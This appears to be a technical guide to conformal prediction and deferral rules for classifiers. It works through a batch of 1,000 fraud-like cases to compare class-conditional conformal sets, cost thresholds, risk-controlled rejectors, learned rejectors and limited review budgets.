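With one α for both classes, the turning point is the classifier's equal error rate, the rate at the cut-off where the share of positives it misses equals the share of negatives it falsely flags. For marginal sets, the turning point is the classifier's error rate when it picks the likelier label. A more accurate classifier reaches the turning point at a smaller α. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova saw the same fall and rise when they tested conformal rules on passport photos.

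The row with the lowest cost, α = 0.60, has the weakest coverage guarantee. Its sets leave out the true label for 58 of the 103 positives and 303 of the 897 negatives. Almost all of those cases have empty sets and go to a reviewer, so leaving out the true label rarely causes a mistake. The system makes only 11 mistakes, the same number as the cost-optimal rule.

Two values of α can also give the same review rate but different error rates. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found this on a dataset of 1,055 chemicals, using a score based on the distance to the nearest example with the same label. They recommend the smaller α because it gives the lower error rate. In that test, at most about 40% of the sets held a single label at any α, so the system had to defer at least about 60% of cases. When the scores are p and 1 − p, some pair of thresholds always gives no deferrals, though using one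 α for both classes may not produce that pair exactly.

Marginal sets do much worse on the batch. At α = 0.10 the single threshold is 0.20, so the system defers only group D and clears group C, where one case in five is positive. The batch costs 410, compared with 295 for the best rule without review.

### Matching α to the costs

The cost thresholds determine the miscoverage levels that make the conformal rule agree with the cost rule. The system should clear a case when p is below C_rev / C_FN, so the label 1 should drop out of the prediction set at that point. This happens when α1, the miscoverage level for positives, equals the share of positives that score below C_rev / C_FN. Similarly, α0, the miscoverage level for negatives, should equal the share of negatives that score above 1 − C_rev / C_FP.

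In the worked batch, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.50. Only group A is below 0.05, and it has 6 of the 103 positives, or 5.8%. Only group E is above 0.50, and it has 5 of the 897 negatives, or 0.56%.

Using those two shares directly would make the system defer all 1,000 cases, because conformal prediction counts the new case along with the calibration cases. At α1 = 6/103, the threshold is the 98th smallest positive score, but groups B to E have only 97 positives. The threshold is therefore in group A, and the label 1 enters every set. The label 0 also enters every set for the same reason.

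Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of each fraction fixes this, giving α1 = 7/104 (about 6.7%) and α0 = 6/898 (about 0.67%). The system then defers B, C and D and reaches the minimum cost of 240. Any rounding should be upwards, because α1 = 0.067 is slightly too small and puts the threshold back in group A.

The matched level for positives, α1, is ten times the level for negatives, α0, even though a missed positive costs ten times as much as a false alarm. This is because each α measures a share of its own class. There are many negatives and nearly all of them have low scores, so only a very small share score above 0.50. A team that sets α1 below α0 because misses cost more could end up far from the rule with the lowest expected cost.

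Because the scores come in five groups, any α1 from 6.8% to 18% combined with any α0 from 0.67% to 4.0% gives the same decisions for this batch. It's safer to choose α1 well inside its range. Suppose the team draws a new calibration set with 103 positives. At α1 = 6.8%, seven positives in group A would be enough to send the whole group to review, which would double the cost of the batch to 480. The chance of that is about 39%. At α1 = 12%, it would take twelve positives, and the chance is under 2%. The opposite mistake, clearing group B automatically, would add only 20 to the cost.

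Reviewers' errors change the thresholds and therefore the matched levels. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, the upper edge of the review band falls to about 0.31, so the system should flag group D without review. The matched α0 rises to 36/898, or 4.0%, and α = 0.10 in both classes happens to give the best rule.

You can also work backwards from a given α to the costs that would justify it. With perfect reviewers, α = 0.10 in both classes is optimal for the batch if a false alarm costs between about 0.63 and 0.83. The actual cost is 1, so 0.10 is too high for negatives.

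This approach needs probabilities that are accurate near the two cost thresholds, and a team that has them could apply the thresholds to p directly. Converting the thresholds to α is still useful because it shows how much protection the cost rule gives. Here, the lowest-cost rule clears about 6% of positives. If a regulator allowed only 2%, the system would have to send group A to review as well. Those 600 reviews would find six positives at a cost of 50 each, while a missed positive costs 10. Either the 2% limit is too strict, or a missed positive really costs much more than 10.

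The team should estimate the matched shares on labelled cases that it didn't use to set the thresholds, because the conformal guarantee assumes that nobody chose α by looking at the calibration cases.

### What the rule guarantees

The system clears a true positive only when the set is {0}, which leaves out the true label. Class-conditional sets leave out the true label for at most a fraction α1 of positives, so the system automatically clears at most that fraction. Likewise, it acts on at most a fraction α0 of negatives. Li and colleagues split the missed positives exactly into those the system clears and those with an empty set. When many sets are empty, the limit on cleared positives is very loose. At α = 0.40, the sets in the worked batch miss 38 positives, but the system clears only six of them.

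The limit holds only on average over calibration sets. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage fell short in 41% of runs. He proposes a correction that picks a stricter threshold, so that a single calibration set meets the target with a chosen probability. With that probability at 90%, coverage fell short in only 9.6% of runs. The correction produces larger prediction sets and so more reviews. On chemical toxicity tests, the average prediction set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.54.

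Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the error rate among the cases that the system decides on its own. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive a formula for it:

error rate among single-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets

Suppose α is 0.10. If half the sets have both labels and none are empty, all the errors are in the other half, so 20% of the automatic decisions are wrong. If 10% of sets are empty and the rest have one label, almost none are wrong. The team can estimate the error rate among automatic decisions without new labels by counting the empty and single-label sets in a batch. The formula is exact if the team adds each new case to the calibration data after its label arrives. With a fixed calibration set, it needs a margin for error because the sample may be unrepresentative.

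The formula can't give separate error rates for positives and negatives, because the classes of new cases are unknown and the empty sets can't be counted by class. The separate rates matter because an error costs 10 or 1 depending on the class.

Coverage doesn't determine the review rate either. *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings* (2020) lists several outcomes that all have 86% coverage. In one, 86% of the sets contain both labels and 14% are empty, so every case goes to review. In another, every set contains a single label, 14% of them are wrong, and no cases go to review.

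Finally, the conformal guarantee does not cover the cost. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, consider the main drawback of the conformal approach to be that the error it controls does not account for deferral. If α is too small, every case gets both labels or none. Their alternative fixes the share of cases that the system decides.

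Zwart gives a way to check afterwards whether the rule makes economic sense. The check is to measure the share of positives among the cases with each type of set, using labelled cases that didn't help to set the thresholds. Clearing the {0} cases is right if their share is at most C_rev / C_FN, and acting on the {1} cases is right if their share is at least 1 − C_rev / C_FP. Deferring a group is right if its share is between the two.

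In the worked batch at α = 0.20, 2.3% of the {0} cases are positive, which is low enough to act on them without review. But 42.5% of the {1} cases are positive, below the required 50%, so reviewing all 200 of them instead of acting on them would cut the cost from 295 to 280.

At α = 0.10, the batch passes all the checks, with 1% positives among the {0} cases, 65% among the {1} cases and 10.7% among the deferred cases. The rule still costs 5 more than it needs to, because group D should go to review and group E should not, but the check averages over both groups.

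### The minimum number of labelled cases

A class with ⌈1/α⌉ − 2 or fewer calibration cases has an infinite threshold, so its label enters every set. The minimum grows quickly as α shrinks:

| α | Cases needed in the class |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 99 |

The matched levels for the worked batch require at least 14 labelled positives and 149 labelled negatives. A classifier that separates the classes better has smaller matched levels, which require more labelled cases.

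If there are too few calibration positives, the system can still act on cases with a high p, but it sends the rest to review. With eight calibration positives and α = 0.10 in both classes, it would send groups A, B and C of the worked batch to review, and the batch would cost 485, more than it would with no reviewers. If there are too few calibration negatives, the system can clear cases but can't act on any.

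The review rate can stay high even when the calibration set reaches the minimum. In Li and colleagues' lung-cancer data, calibration sets of 31 patients had eight or fewer positives in 77% of random splits, and 95% of patients needed review. With 55 calibration patients, only 4% of splits had so few positives, but 85% of patients still needed review.

### More than two classes

A confidence threshold and a set-size rule can send different cases to review only when there are three or more classes, because with two classes the probability of the less likely label is always 1 minus that of the likelier one.

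For example, suppose a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.30. A case with probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24 has one label in its set, so the system acts on it. A case with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 has two, so the system defers it. A confidence rejector can't act on the first case and defer the second, because the classifier is more confident about the second. If all errors cost the same, the conformal rule also defers the wrong case, since acting on the first is wrong 50% of the time and acting on the second is wrong 45% of the time.

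The number of labels also doesn't reliably show whether a case needs a reviewer. If a bank's classifier separates stolen cards from account takeovers, a set of those two labels still leads to one action, blocking the payment. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that minimising set size is equivalent to minimising expected cost if each extra option adds to the cost. That assumption doesn't hold when some pairs of labels lead to the same action and others don't. The cost rule is easier to apply in such cases because it compares the costs of actions and ignores the number of labels.

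Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting the problem into several two-class problems, each separating one class from all the others with its own pair of thresholds. The system still needs a rule for cases that are assigned to several classes or to none.

The minimum count also becomes harder to meet, because each class must meet it separately. If one class has too few calibration cases, every set includes its label, so no other label can appear alone. If two classes have too few, every set holds at least two labels and the system defers every case.

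## Choose between conformal, confidence-based and risk-controlled rejectors

With two classes, the conformal abstention rule and most of its alternatives amount to cut-offs on p. The rules differ in whether a team sets the cut-offs from a review rate, the costs, a coverage target or a limit on errors. This choice determines which cases reach a reviewer and what the team can promise about the rest.

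### Tune a confidence threshold

A team can tune the threshold of a confidence rejector to a review rate or to cost.

You can reach a target review rate by scoring a recent batch of cases and setting the confidence threshold so that that share of them falls below it. This needs no labels, because the review rate depends only on the scores. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities either, since, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, they only have to rank cases correctly.

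To minimise cost, you can use labelled cases from outside the training data to add up the cost of missed positives, false alarms and reviews at each candidate threshold, then keep the threshold with the lowest total. You should then measure its cost again on other labelled cases, because a threshold usually looks better than it is on the data used to choose it.

In the worked batch, the classifier is 99% confident about group A, 94% about B, 90% about E, 80% about C and 60% about D. A rising threshold therefore defers D first, then C, E, B and A. If the system decides the remaining cases with the cost-based cut-off of 0.09, the results are:

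| Groups deferred | Reviews | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 295 |
| D | 50 | 290 |
| C, D | 150 | 260 |
| C, D, E | 200 | 280 |
| B, C, D, E | 400 | 260 |
| all | 1,000 | 500 |

A single confidence threshold can get the cost down to 260 at best, compared with the minimum of 240, because it can't defer B without also deferring E. Reviewing E costs 20 more than it saves.

How the system decides the remaining cases matters even more. If it picks the likelier label, as it did with the marginal sets at α = 0.10, deferring only D costs 410 instead of 290.

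### Use two thresholds when the errors cost different amounts

The asymmetric two-threshold rule defers the cases inside the review band. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025) prove in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* that the cases worth deferring always form a single interval of scores. The cost of the best automatic decision is concave in p and the cost of abstaining is a straight line, so abstaining can be cheaper only between the two points where they cross. The proof also allows the cost of abstaining to depend on the true label, so it covers reviewers who miss positives more often than they raise false alarms.

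With calibrated probabilities, the team can calculate both cut-offs from the costs. Without them, it can search labelled cases for the pair with the lowest total cost, but the result depends on a small number of positives. In a labelled sample with the same make-up as the worked batch, clearing group B looks cheaper than reviewing it if nine or fewer of its 200 cases are positive. The expected number is 12, but there is about a 23% chance of nine or fewer, in which case the search would clear B. That mistake adds only 20 to the cost of the batch.

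These rules are designed to keep the average cost low, but they don't limit any type of error, even when many positive cases get probabilities that are too low.

### Guarantee the error rate among automatic decisions

A risk-controlled rejector starts from a limit on errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer this approach because meaningful costs are often hard to specify, and they give the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. In their method, the user chooses the highest acceptable error rate among the cases that the system decides, and a small probability δ that the true rate exceeds the bound. The method then searches for a threshold:

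1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and pick a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would occur with probability only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds in the search.
4. If the bound is below the limit, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat until the search ends.

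The method divides δ by k because each threshold it tries is another chance for a lucky sample to make it look better than it is. With 1,000 labelled cases, the search takes ten steps.

The bound can be well above the observed error rate. If δ is 0.10 and the system accepts 600 of the 1,000 cases with six errors, the observed rate is 1% but the bound is about 2.4%. Even with no errors, the system would need at least 459 accepted cases to certify a 1% limit in this setting.

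With enough data, guaranteeing the error limit requires only modest extra review. On CIFAR-10, which contains small images in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv started with a classifier that had an error rate of about 6.5%. With a limit of 1%, δ of 0.001 and about 5,000 labelled images, the system decided 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of them wrong.

*Learn then Test* (2021) turns the same problem into a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, it uses exact binomial probabilities to test whether the error rate among accepted cases could exceed the limit. It keeps only the thresholds for which the test rules this out.

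### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal guarantee from omitted labels to other losses. Let λ be a setting that makes the rule more cautious as it rises, and let R(λ) be the average loss on n calibration cases. If no single loss can exceed B, the method picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

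The second term assigns the new case the worst possible loss. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α. Under mild conditions it is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), so little of the allowed loss goes unused. If the loss is 1 when the set omits the true label and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

The conformal guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound holds for a single labelled sample with probability 1 − δ. Their bound gives a stronger guarantee to a team that will calibrate only once, but it sends more cases to review.

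Conformal risk control also requires a monotone loss, meaning one that never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. Missed positives per 1,000 cases meet this requirement if greater caution only moves cases from "clear" to "review". The total decision cost doesn't, because in the worked batch it falls from 295 to 240 as B, C and D go to review, then rises to 480 if A goes too. Conformal risk control can therefore cap the harm from errors, but not the total decision cost. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss isn't monotone, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α is.

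### A cap on missed positives in the worked batch

Suppose the team allows at most 10 missed positives per 1,000 cases. Without review, the system clears A and B and misses 18. Conformal risk control can enforce the limit by lowering the cut-off for clearing cases. Cases between the new cut-off and 0.09 then go to review, and cases above 0.09 are still flagged automatically.

With α = 0.01, B = 1 and 1,000 calibration cases like those in the batch, the formula allows nine missed positives, since (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.01. Clearing only group A misses six positives, so the rule sends all of group B to review. That takes 200 reviews, and the batch costs 275.

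A review in group C saves 0.30, three times as much as one in B, but C gets no reviews. The system already flags every case in C, so it misses no positives there, and the 80 false alarms in C don't count towards the cap.

The team has to decide which error to limit before choosing a risk-controlled rejector, because limiting a different error would change which groups the system defers. If the team limited the error rate among automatic decisions to 5%, the system would defer C and D. The other 850 cases would contain 23 errors, or 2.7%, and the batch would cost 260. But the system would still miss 18 positives.

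If reviewers can take every case worth reviewing, the cap changes nothing, because the cost rule already misses only six positives.

With only 100 reviews, deferring whole groups can't meet the cap, because B has 200 cases. Reviewing half of B and clearing the rest would still leave 12 missed positives, so meeting the cap requires flagging some or all of B automatically. Flagging all of it would cause 188 false alarms and bring the cost to 363 with no reviews, which is 68 more than the best rule without a cap.

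A cap on missed positives per 1,000 cases is also useless when positives are very rare. On Pix, a bank could clear every transfer and miss only about 0.06 frauds per 1,000. The bank would instead need to limit the share of frauds it clears, which means calibrating on frauds alone. This requires the same minimum number of labelled positives as class-conditional conformal prediction.

### Why error among accepted cases is harder to control

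Deferring one more case can't increase the number of errors the system makes, but it can increase the error rate among the cases it still decides. Suppose the system decides ten cases and gets one wrong. If a higher threshold defers one of the nine correct cases, the error rate rises from 10% to 11%. The rate's denominator also changes with the threshold, so the proof behind conformal risk control doesn't apply. A strict threshold also leaves fewer accepted cases from which to estimate the rate.

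In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) rewrites the limit on the error rate among accepted cases as a limit on the average loss over all cases. An accepted case has a loss of 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, and a deferred case has a loss of α. The average loss is at most α exactly when the error rate among accepted cases is at most α. When the threshold moves so that an accepted case is deferred, its loss falls from 1 to α if the decision was wrong and rises from 0 to α if it was right, so the loss isn't monotone in the threshold.

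He proves that the guarantee still nearly holds if the threshold is stable, meaning that adding or removing one labelled case barely changes the risk. The risk can then exceed its limit, α, by at most a stability term, β. In a test with 1,000 labelled images from ImageNet and a 90% accuracy target, he estimated β at 0.006. Without correction, accuracy among accepted images was slightly below 90%. Lowering α by β brought it slightly above 90%, while *Learn then Test* deferred more images than necessary.

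He estimates β by resampling the calibration data and has not proved that the estimate is reliable. His stated bound also leaves out a division by the share of cases accepted. The rewritten loss is an average over all cases, so the excess error among accepted cases is β divided by that share. If the system accepted only 20% of cases, a β of 0.006 would allow an excess of three percentage points.

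Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the ratio directly. Their method tests a fixed list of thresholds on labelled cases and certifies three quantities together: the error among accepted cases, the share accepted and the system's value after subtracting the cost of deferrals. If no threshold meets the requirements, it reports that the target is infeasible. The certificate gets looser as the required share of accepted cases shrinks, but more slowly than with a standard method. On one of their image datasets, a simpler method did better.

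*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) bounds how far the risk can exceed its target. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) gives each new case an e-value, a number that measures the evidence for trusting the model, and uses it to decide whether to trust or defer. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses the problem of limiting misses and false alarms separately among the decided cases, which matters when a miss costs ten times as much.

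### Select the cases first, then control the risk

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) avoids the changing denominator by splitting the task into two stages.

- **Selection.** The method sets a confidence threshold so that it accepts at least a chosen share of cases, such as 70%. This stage uses no labels.
- **Risk control.** The method runs conformal risk control on the accepted calibration cases only. The loss has to be monotone, such as whether the prediction set omits the true label, and the method enlarges the sets until the loss is low enough.

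The selection has to treat the new case like the calibration cases. If the threshold comes from the calibration cases alone, the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case are no longer exchangeable. The exact version of the method therefore recalculates the threshold for each new case with that case included, which is slow.

A faster version sets the threshold once. It counts the loss over all calibration cases, with zero for rejected ones, and lowers the allowed loss in case it overestimates the share accepted. With 1,000 calibration cases, 700 of them accepted, and α = 0.10, the exact version allows 69 errors under the conformal risk control formula. The faster version, with a 10% chance of failure, allows 65. Xu and colleagues' formula rounds up where the original formula requires rounding down, so their version can allow one error too many.

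An accepted case may still need human review, because the second stage meets its target by adding labels to the prediction set. With a 70% acceptance target and α = 0.10, the sets in the experiments held about 2.5 labels on average, on both CIFAR-10 and eye scans with five grades of disease. With two classes, an accepted case whose set contains both labels still has to go to a reviewer, so the real review rate can exceed the rate chosen in the first stage.

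### Learned rejectors

A confidence rejector doesn't account for how accurate the reviewers are on a given kind of case. If the classifier is 60% sure and the reviewer would be right only half the time, deferring makes the decision worse. In learning to defer, a second model, the rejector, estimates whether the classifier or the human is more likely to be right and assigns the case accordingly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) helped establish the approach, and *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extends it to teams, using conformal methods to choose which experts to combine. The main drawback is that the rejector needs records of reviewers' decisions as well as the true labels.

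The rejector can be wrong. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, put a conformal prediction set around its choice. The set may contain "defer", "don't defer" or both. If it contains both, it is uncertain who should decide. They report that using this uncertainty made decisions safer on tasks that included image and hate speech classification. For a fraud team, cases whose set contains both options might be good candidates for a senior analyst.

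*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) does not train a rejector. The system acts when the conformal set holds one label, and otherwise picks a reviewer based on each reviewer's past mistakes. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CAP*, train a policy that chooses α for each question put to a language model, so that the model can give one answer, several or none. They report keeping 90% coverage, but they guarantee only that the measured coverage is a reliable estimate of the true coverage, which is weaker than guaranteeing that coverage meets the target.

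### Expected cost or the worst case

The choice between these rules also depends on the team's goal. The cost rule acts as if the calibrated probabilities were correct. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that no other rule using only those probabilities gives a better average outcome.

Their own result concerns people who want to be fairly sure of avoiding a bad outcome. Such a person cares about value at risk, which here means the cost that they will not exceed with probability 1 − α. Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets contain all the information this person needs. Given a set, the person should pick the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. With the costs from the worked batch and a perfect reviewer, the worst outcomes are:

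| Prediction set | Clear | Flag | Review | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | clear |
| {1} | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | flag |
| {0, 1} | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | review |

This is the conformal abstention rule, so it has a justification in decision theory as long as a review costs less than a false alarm. But the best actions would be the same if a missed positive cost 1,000 instead of 10, because value at risk ignores the remaining fraction α of cases, which contains the missed positives.

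Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object to this and keep expected cost as the objective. They assume that the true label could fall outside the set with probability up to α, and they calculate the highest expected cost of each action:

worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside the set − worst cost inside the set)

The second term applies only when the worst cost outside the set is higher than the worst cost inside it. For a case with the set {0}, clearing costs 0 if the set is right and 10 if it is wrong. At α = 0.10, the formula gives a cost of 1.0 for clearing and 0.5 for reviewing, so the case should go to review. Clearing is better only if α is at most 0.05, which equals C_rev / C_FN.

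This caution nearly doubles the cost in the worked batch. With class-conditional sets at α = 0.10, the ordinary conformal rule costs 245. Wang and Dobriban's formula, applied to the same sets, also sends the 600 cases of group A to review, which raises the cost to 485. The extra reviews guard against the possibility that 10% of those cases are positive, but the true share is 1%. A team with calibrated probabilities knows the true share and can avoid the extra cost.

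Their theorem also assumes that the sets reach their coverage for every kind of case, which conformal prediction can't generally guarantee. They still report fewer critical mistakes in tests with ordinary conformal sets, especially when errors outside the set were costly. Their method designs the sets to reduce the worst-case cost, so it could do better on the batch than the formula alone.

I would settle the dispute by asking how far the team trusts its probabilities at low values of p, where the costly misses occur. A bank that handles millions of modest transfers can absorb a single loss, so it should care about its average loss and spend money on checking the probabilities rather than on hedging against errors in them. Paying for extra reviews makes more sense when one error could be catastrophic and there are too few positives to check the probabilities.

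### What each rule controls

| Rule | What it controls | What it needs | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold set to a review rate | Share of cases sent to review | Scores that rank cases correctly, with no labels | Errors and cost |
| Confidence threshold tuned to cost | Average cost on the tuning data | Labelled cases and cost figures | Each type of error, and the number of reviews |
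| Two cost-based thresholds | Expected decision cost | Cost figures, and probabilities that are accurate near the thresholds | Number of reviews, and errors if the probabilities are wrong |
| Conformal abstention with class-conditional sets | Share of each class whose set omits the true label | Enough labelled cases in each class | Cost, review rate and error among automatic decisions |
| Guaranteed-risk selective classification | Error rate among automatic decisions, with high probability | Hundreds of accepted labelled cases for a low limit | Cost, review rate and the balance between misses and false alarms |
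| Conformal risk control | Average of a monotone loss, such as missed positives per case | Labelled cases and a loss that never rises with caution | Cost, review rate and any error outside the chosen loss |
| Selective conformal risk control | Share of cases accepted, and a monotone loss among them | Labelled cases and a confidence score | Cost, and how many accepted cases still have several labels |
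| Learned rejector | Average loss of the classifier and reviewers together, on the training data | Records of reviewers' decisions and true labels | The rejector's own mistakes, unless the team calibrates it |
| Worst-case rule on prediction sets | Highest expected cost that the coverage level allows | Cost figures and sets with reliable coverage for each kind of case | Average cost and number of reviews |

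## Fit the rule to a limited number of reviews

The cost rule sends 350 of the 1,000 cases in the worked batch to review. If the reviewers can take only 100, the team has to choose which of the 350 to drop. The best policy ranks cases by expected saving and reviews them from the top until the reviews run out or the savings reach zero. Yu and colleagues give a short proof:

- Reviewing a case lowers the total cost by that case's expected saving, whatever happens to the other cases.
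- The total saving from a group of reviews is therefore the sum of the individual savings.
- Among all groups of k cases, the k cases with the largest savings have the largest sum. Removing a case with a negative saving raises the sum further.

In the batch, each review saves 0.30 in group C and 0.10 in groups B and D, so all 100 reviews should go to C. This lowers the cost from 295 to 265.

Ranking by lowest confidence costs more than ranking by saving. It picks the 50 cases of D, at 60% confidence, and then half of C, at 80%. The D reviews save 5 in total and the C reviews save 15, so the batch costs 275. If reviewers get 5% of cases wrong, reviews of D lose money, and the batch costs 293.5, barely less than with no review. Ranking by saving then costs 279.

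Ranking by lowest confidence puts cases near p = 0.50 first, while ranking by expected saving puts cases near the cut-off between clearing and flagging first, which is p = 1/11 with these costs. A team with very few reviews should use them on cases that are about 91% likely to be negative.

When error costs vary from case to case, the ranking can look even stranger. With Elkan's fraud costs and a $5 review, the expected saving from review is about $15 for a $1,000 payment with a 2% chance of fraud and about $7 for a $20 payment with a 40% chance. The $1,000 payment should therefore go to review first, even though it is much less likely to be fraudulent.

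*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the priority for reviewing a language model's answer should depend on how likely the answer is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix it, how much harm it would do and what the review costs. In its test, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure when reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Ranking by review value did better on a second measure at every budget, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can correct.

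Review times can differ too. If the budget is in hours, the team should rank cases by saving per minute of review. For example, if a case in C still saves 0.30 and a case in B still saves 0.10, but the case in C takes four times as long, a minute spent on B saves more.

### Each extra review saves less

The most valuable cases go first, so each review saves no more than the one before it. The curve of cost against budget is therefore convex, falling steeply at first and then leveling off.

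| Reviews allowed | Cases reviewed | Cost | Saving from one more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 295 | 0.30 |
| 50 | half of C | 280 | 0.30 |
| 100 | C | 265 | 0.10 |
| 200 | C and 100 from B and D | 255 | 0.10 |
| 350 | B, C and D | 240 | none |
| 500 | B, C and D | 240 | none |

The first 100 reviews save 30 and the next 250 save only 25. A manager who knows only that 350 reviews are worthwhile could easily overestimate the loss from hiring fewer reviewers.

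The proof assumes that the saving from reviewing one case doesn't depend on which other cases are reviewed. This fails for two payments from the same stolen account, because a reviewer who recognises the first as fraud has in effect decided the second too. It also fails when cases queue, since each additional case makes the others wait longer.

### A budget acts like a higher review cost

The saving from one more review is the shadow price of the budget. Economists use the term for what a little more of a scarce resource would be worth. The team can add this price to C_rev and then apply the cost rule to each case separately. If λ is the shadow price, the review band becomes:

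- lower edge: (C_rev + λ) / C_FN
- upper edge: 1 − (C_rev + λ) / C_FP

With a budget of 100 reviews for the batch, any λ between 0.10 and 0.30 gives the right answer. At λ = 0.20, a review effectively costs 0.70 and the band runs from 0.07 to 0.30, so it contains only group C. A smaller budget raises λ and narrows the band around 1/11. The band disappears at λ = 0.41, where the effective review cost reaches the ceiling of 0.91.

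The price can also be used to decide whether to buy more reviews. After the first 100, the next case reviewed would come from B or D, and reviewing it would avoid an expected cost of 0.60. Overtime at 0.55 per review is therefore worth paying for, but an agency that charges 0.70 is too expensive.

If every review costs the same and the budget can't cover every case worth reviewing, the review cost C_rev doesn't affect which cases are reviewed. Lowering C_rev from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the saving from each review by 0.3, so the ranking of cases stays the same. A team that can't agree on what a review costs can still choose which 100 cases to review, as long as it knows the two error costs.

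### Tune the miscoverage levels to the budget

The conformal abstention rule has no setting for the number of reviews. The version Singh and colleagues use assigns a cost to each review but doesn't limit the number. A team with a budget has to adjust α until the number of deferred cases fits the budget.

With a single α for both classes, the class-conditional sets defer no cases in the batch when α is between about 0.18 and 0.34, and at least 200 at any other value. With 100 reviews available, the team's best option is an α that uses none of them, at a cost of 295.

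Setting a separate error level for each class solves the problem. With α1 = 0.20 for positives and α0 = 0.10 for negatives, the prediction set includes label 1 when p ≥ 0.20 and label 0 when p ≤ 0.20. Only group C gets both labels, so the system defers exactly 100 cases and the batch costs 265.

The team can find such a pair from the shadow price:

1. Calculate the expected saving for recent cases and find the λ at which the number of cases inside the band matches the budget.
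2. On labelled cases, count the positives below the band and the negatives above it. At λ = 0.20, there are 18 of the 103 positives and 35 of the 897 negatives.
3. Add 1 to each count and to each class size. This gives minimum levels of 19/104, or 18.3%, for α1 and 36/898, or 4.0%, for α0.
4. Fix the levels, and then set the two conformal thresholds on a different set of labelled cases.

α1 can range from 18.3% up to 37.5%, and α0 from 4.0% up to 12.9%, without changing any decision in the batch. An α1 of 20% is close to the lower end of its range. If the team drew a new calibration set with 103 positives, there would be about a one in three chance that group B also got both labels, which would send 300 cases to reviewers who can take 100. Raising α1 to 27% cuts the chance of deferring the wrong groups to under 3%, but weakens the coverage guarantee for positives.

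### Why the final calibration set has to be separate

α can't come from the calibration cases themselves. Suppose, for example, that 10% of positives really score below the band. In a sample of 100 positives, there is about a 21% chance that seven or fewer do. A team that used such a sample both to choose α1 and to calibrate would promise to miss at most 8/101, or 7.9%, of positives when the true rate is 10%.

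Searching for the lowest-cost pair makes this worse, because the search tends to pick pairs that look good by luck. A fresh calibration set removes the bias, but if positives are scarce, splitting them between two sets leaves few in each.

If the thresholds set on fresh data send too many cases to review, the team can't adjust α on that same data and keep the guarantee. It needs another fresh dataset or a different way to enforce the review limit.

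### What the guarantee means after loosening

At α1 = 0.20, the system is guaranteed to clear at most 20% of positives, on average over calibration sets. In the batch it cleared 18 of 103, or 17.5%. With unlimited reviews, the matched level was 6.7% and the system cleared six positives.

The rule has only two thresholds, so a team can't choose α1, α0 and the review rate independently. A regulator's limit on missed positives might fix α1, and the review budget might then fix α0. The system would have to flag more negatives automatically to stay within both limits.

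Suppose the team keeps α = 0.10 in both classes, reviews the 100 most valuable of the 300 deferred cases and decides the rest automatically. In the batch, the system would review C and clear B, and the cost would again be 265. However, it would clear 17.5% of positives, although the sets nominally miss at most 10%. The sets for group B still contain the true label, but the system clears the group anyway. Any limit on cleared positives that the team reports should therefore account for how the system decides the deferred cases that nobody reviews.

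The default decision for cases the reviewers can't get to also affects cost. Suppose reviewers pick 100 of those 300 cases at random. If the system decides the other 200 by the cost-based cut-off, the batch costs about 278. If the other 200 go through unreviewed, as held transfers do on Pix when the time runs out, the batch costs about 358, which is more than it would cost to have no reviewers and flag group C automatically.

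### Control the review rate with unlabelled cases

As with a confidence threshold, the team can set the review rate without labels. It calculates the expected saving from reviewing each case in a recent batch and uses those values to choose a cutoff. To review 10% of cases, it sets the cutoff at the 90th percentile, or at zero if that percentile is negative.

Denis and Hebiri study this idea for errors of equal cost, where ranking cases by saving is the same as ranking them by confidence. Their rule decides the share ε of the population with the highest confidence and defers the rest, so the probability of deferral is exactly 1 − ε. Among all rules that decide the same share of cases, theirs has the lowest error rate on the decided cases. To apply it, a team needs a good estimate of the probabilities and a sample of unlabelled cases.

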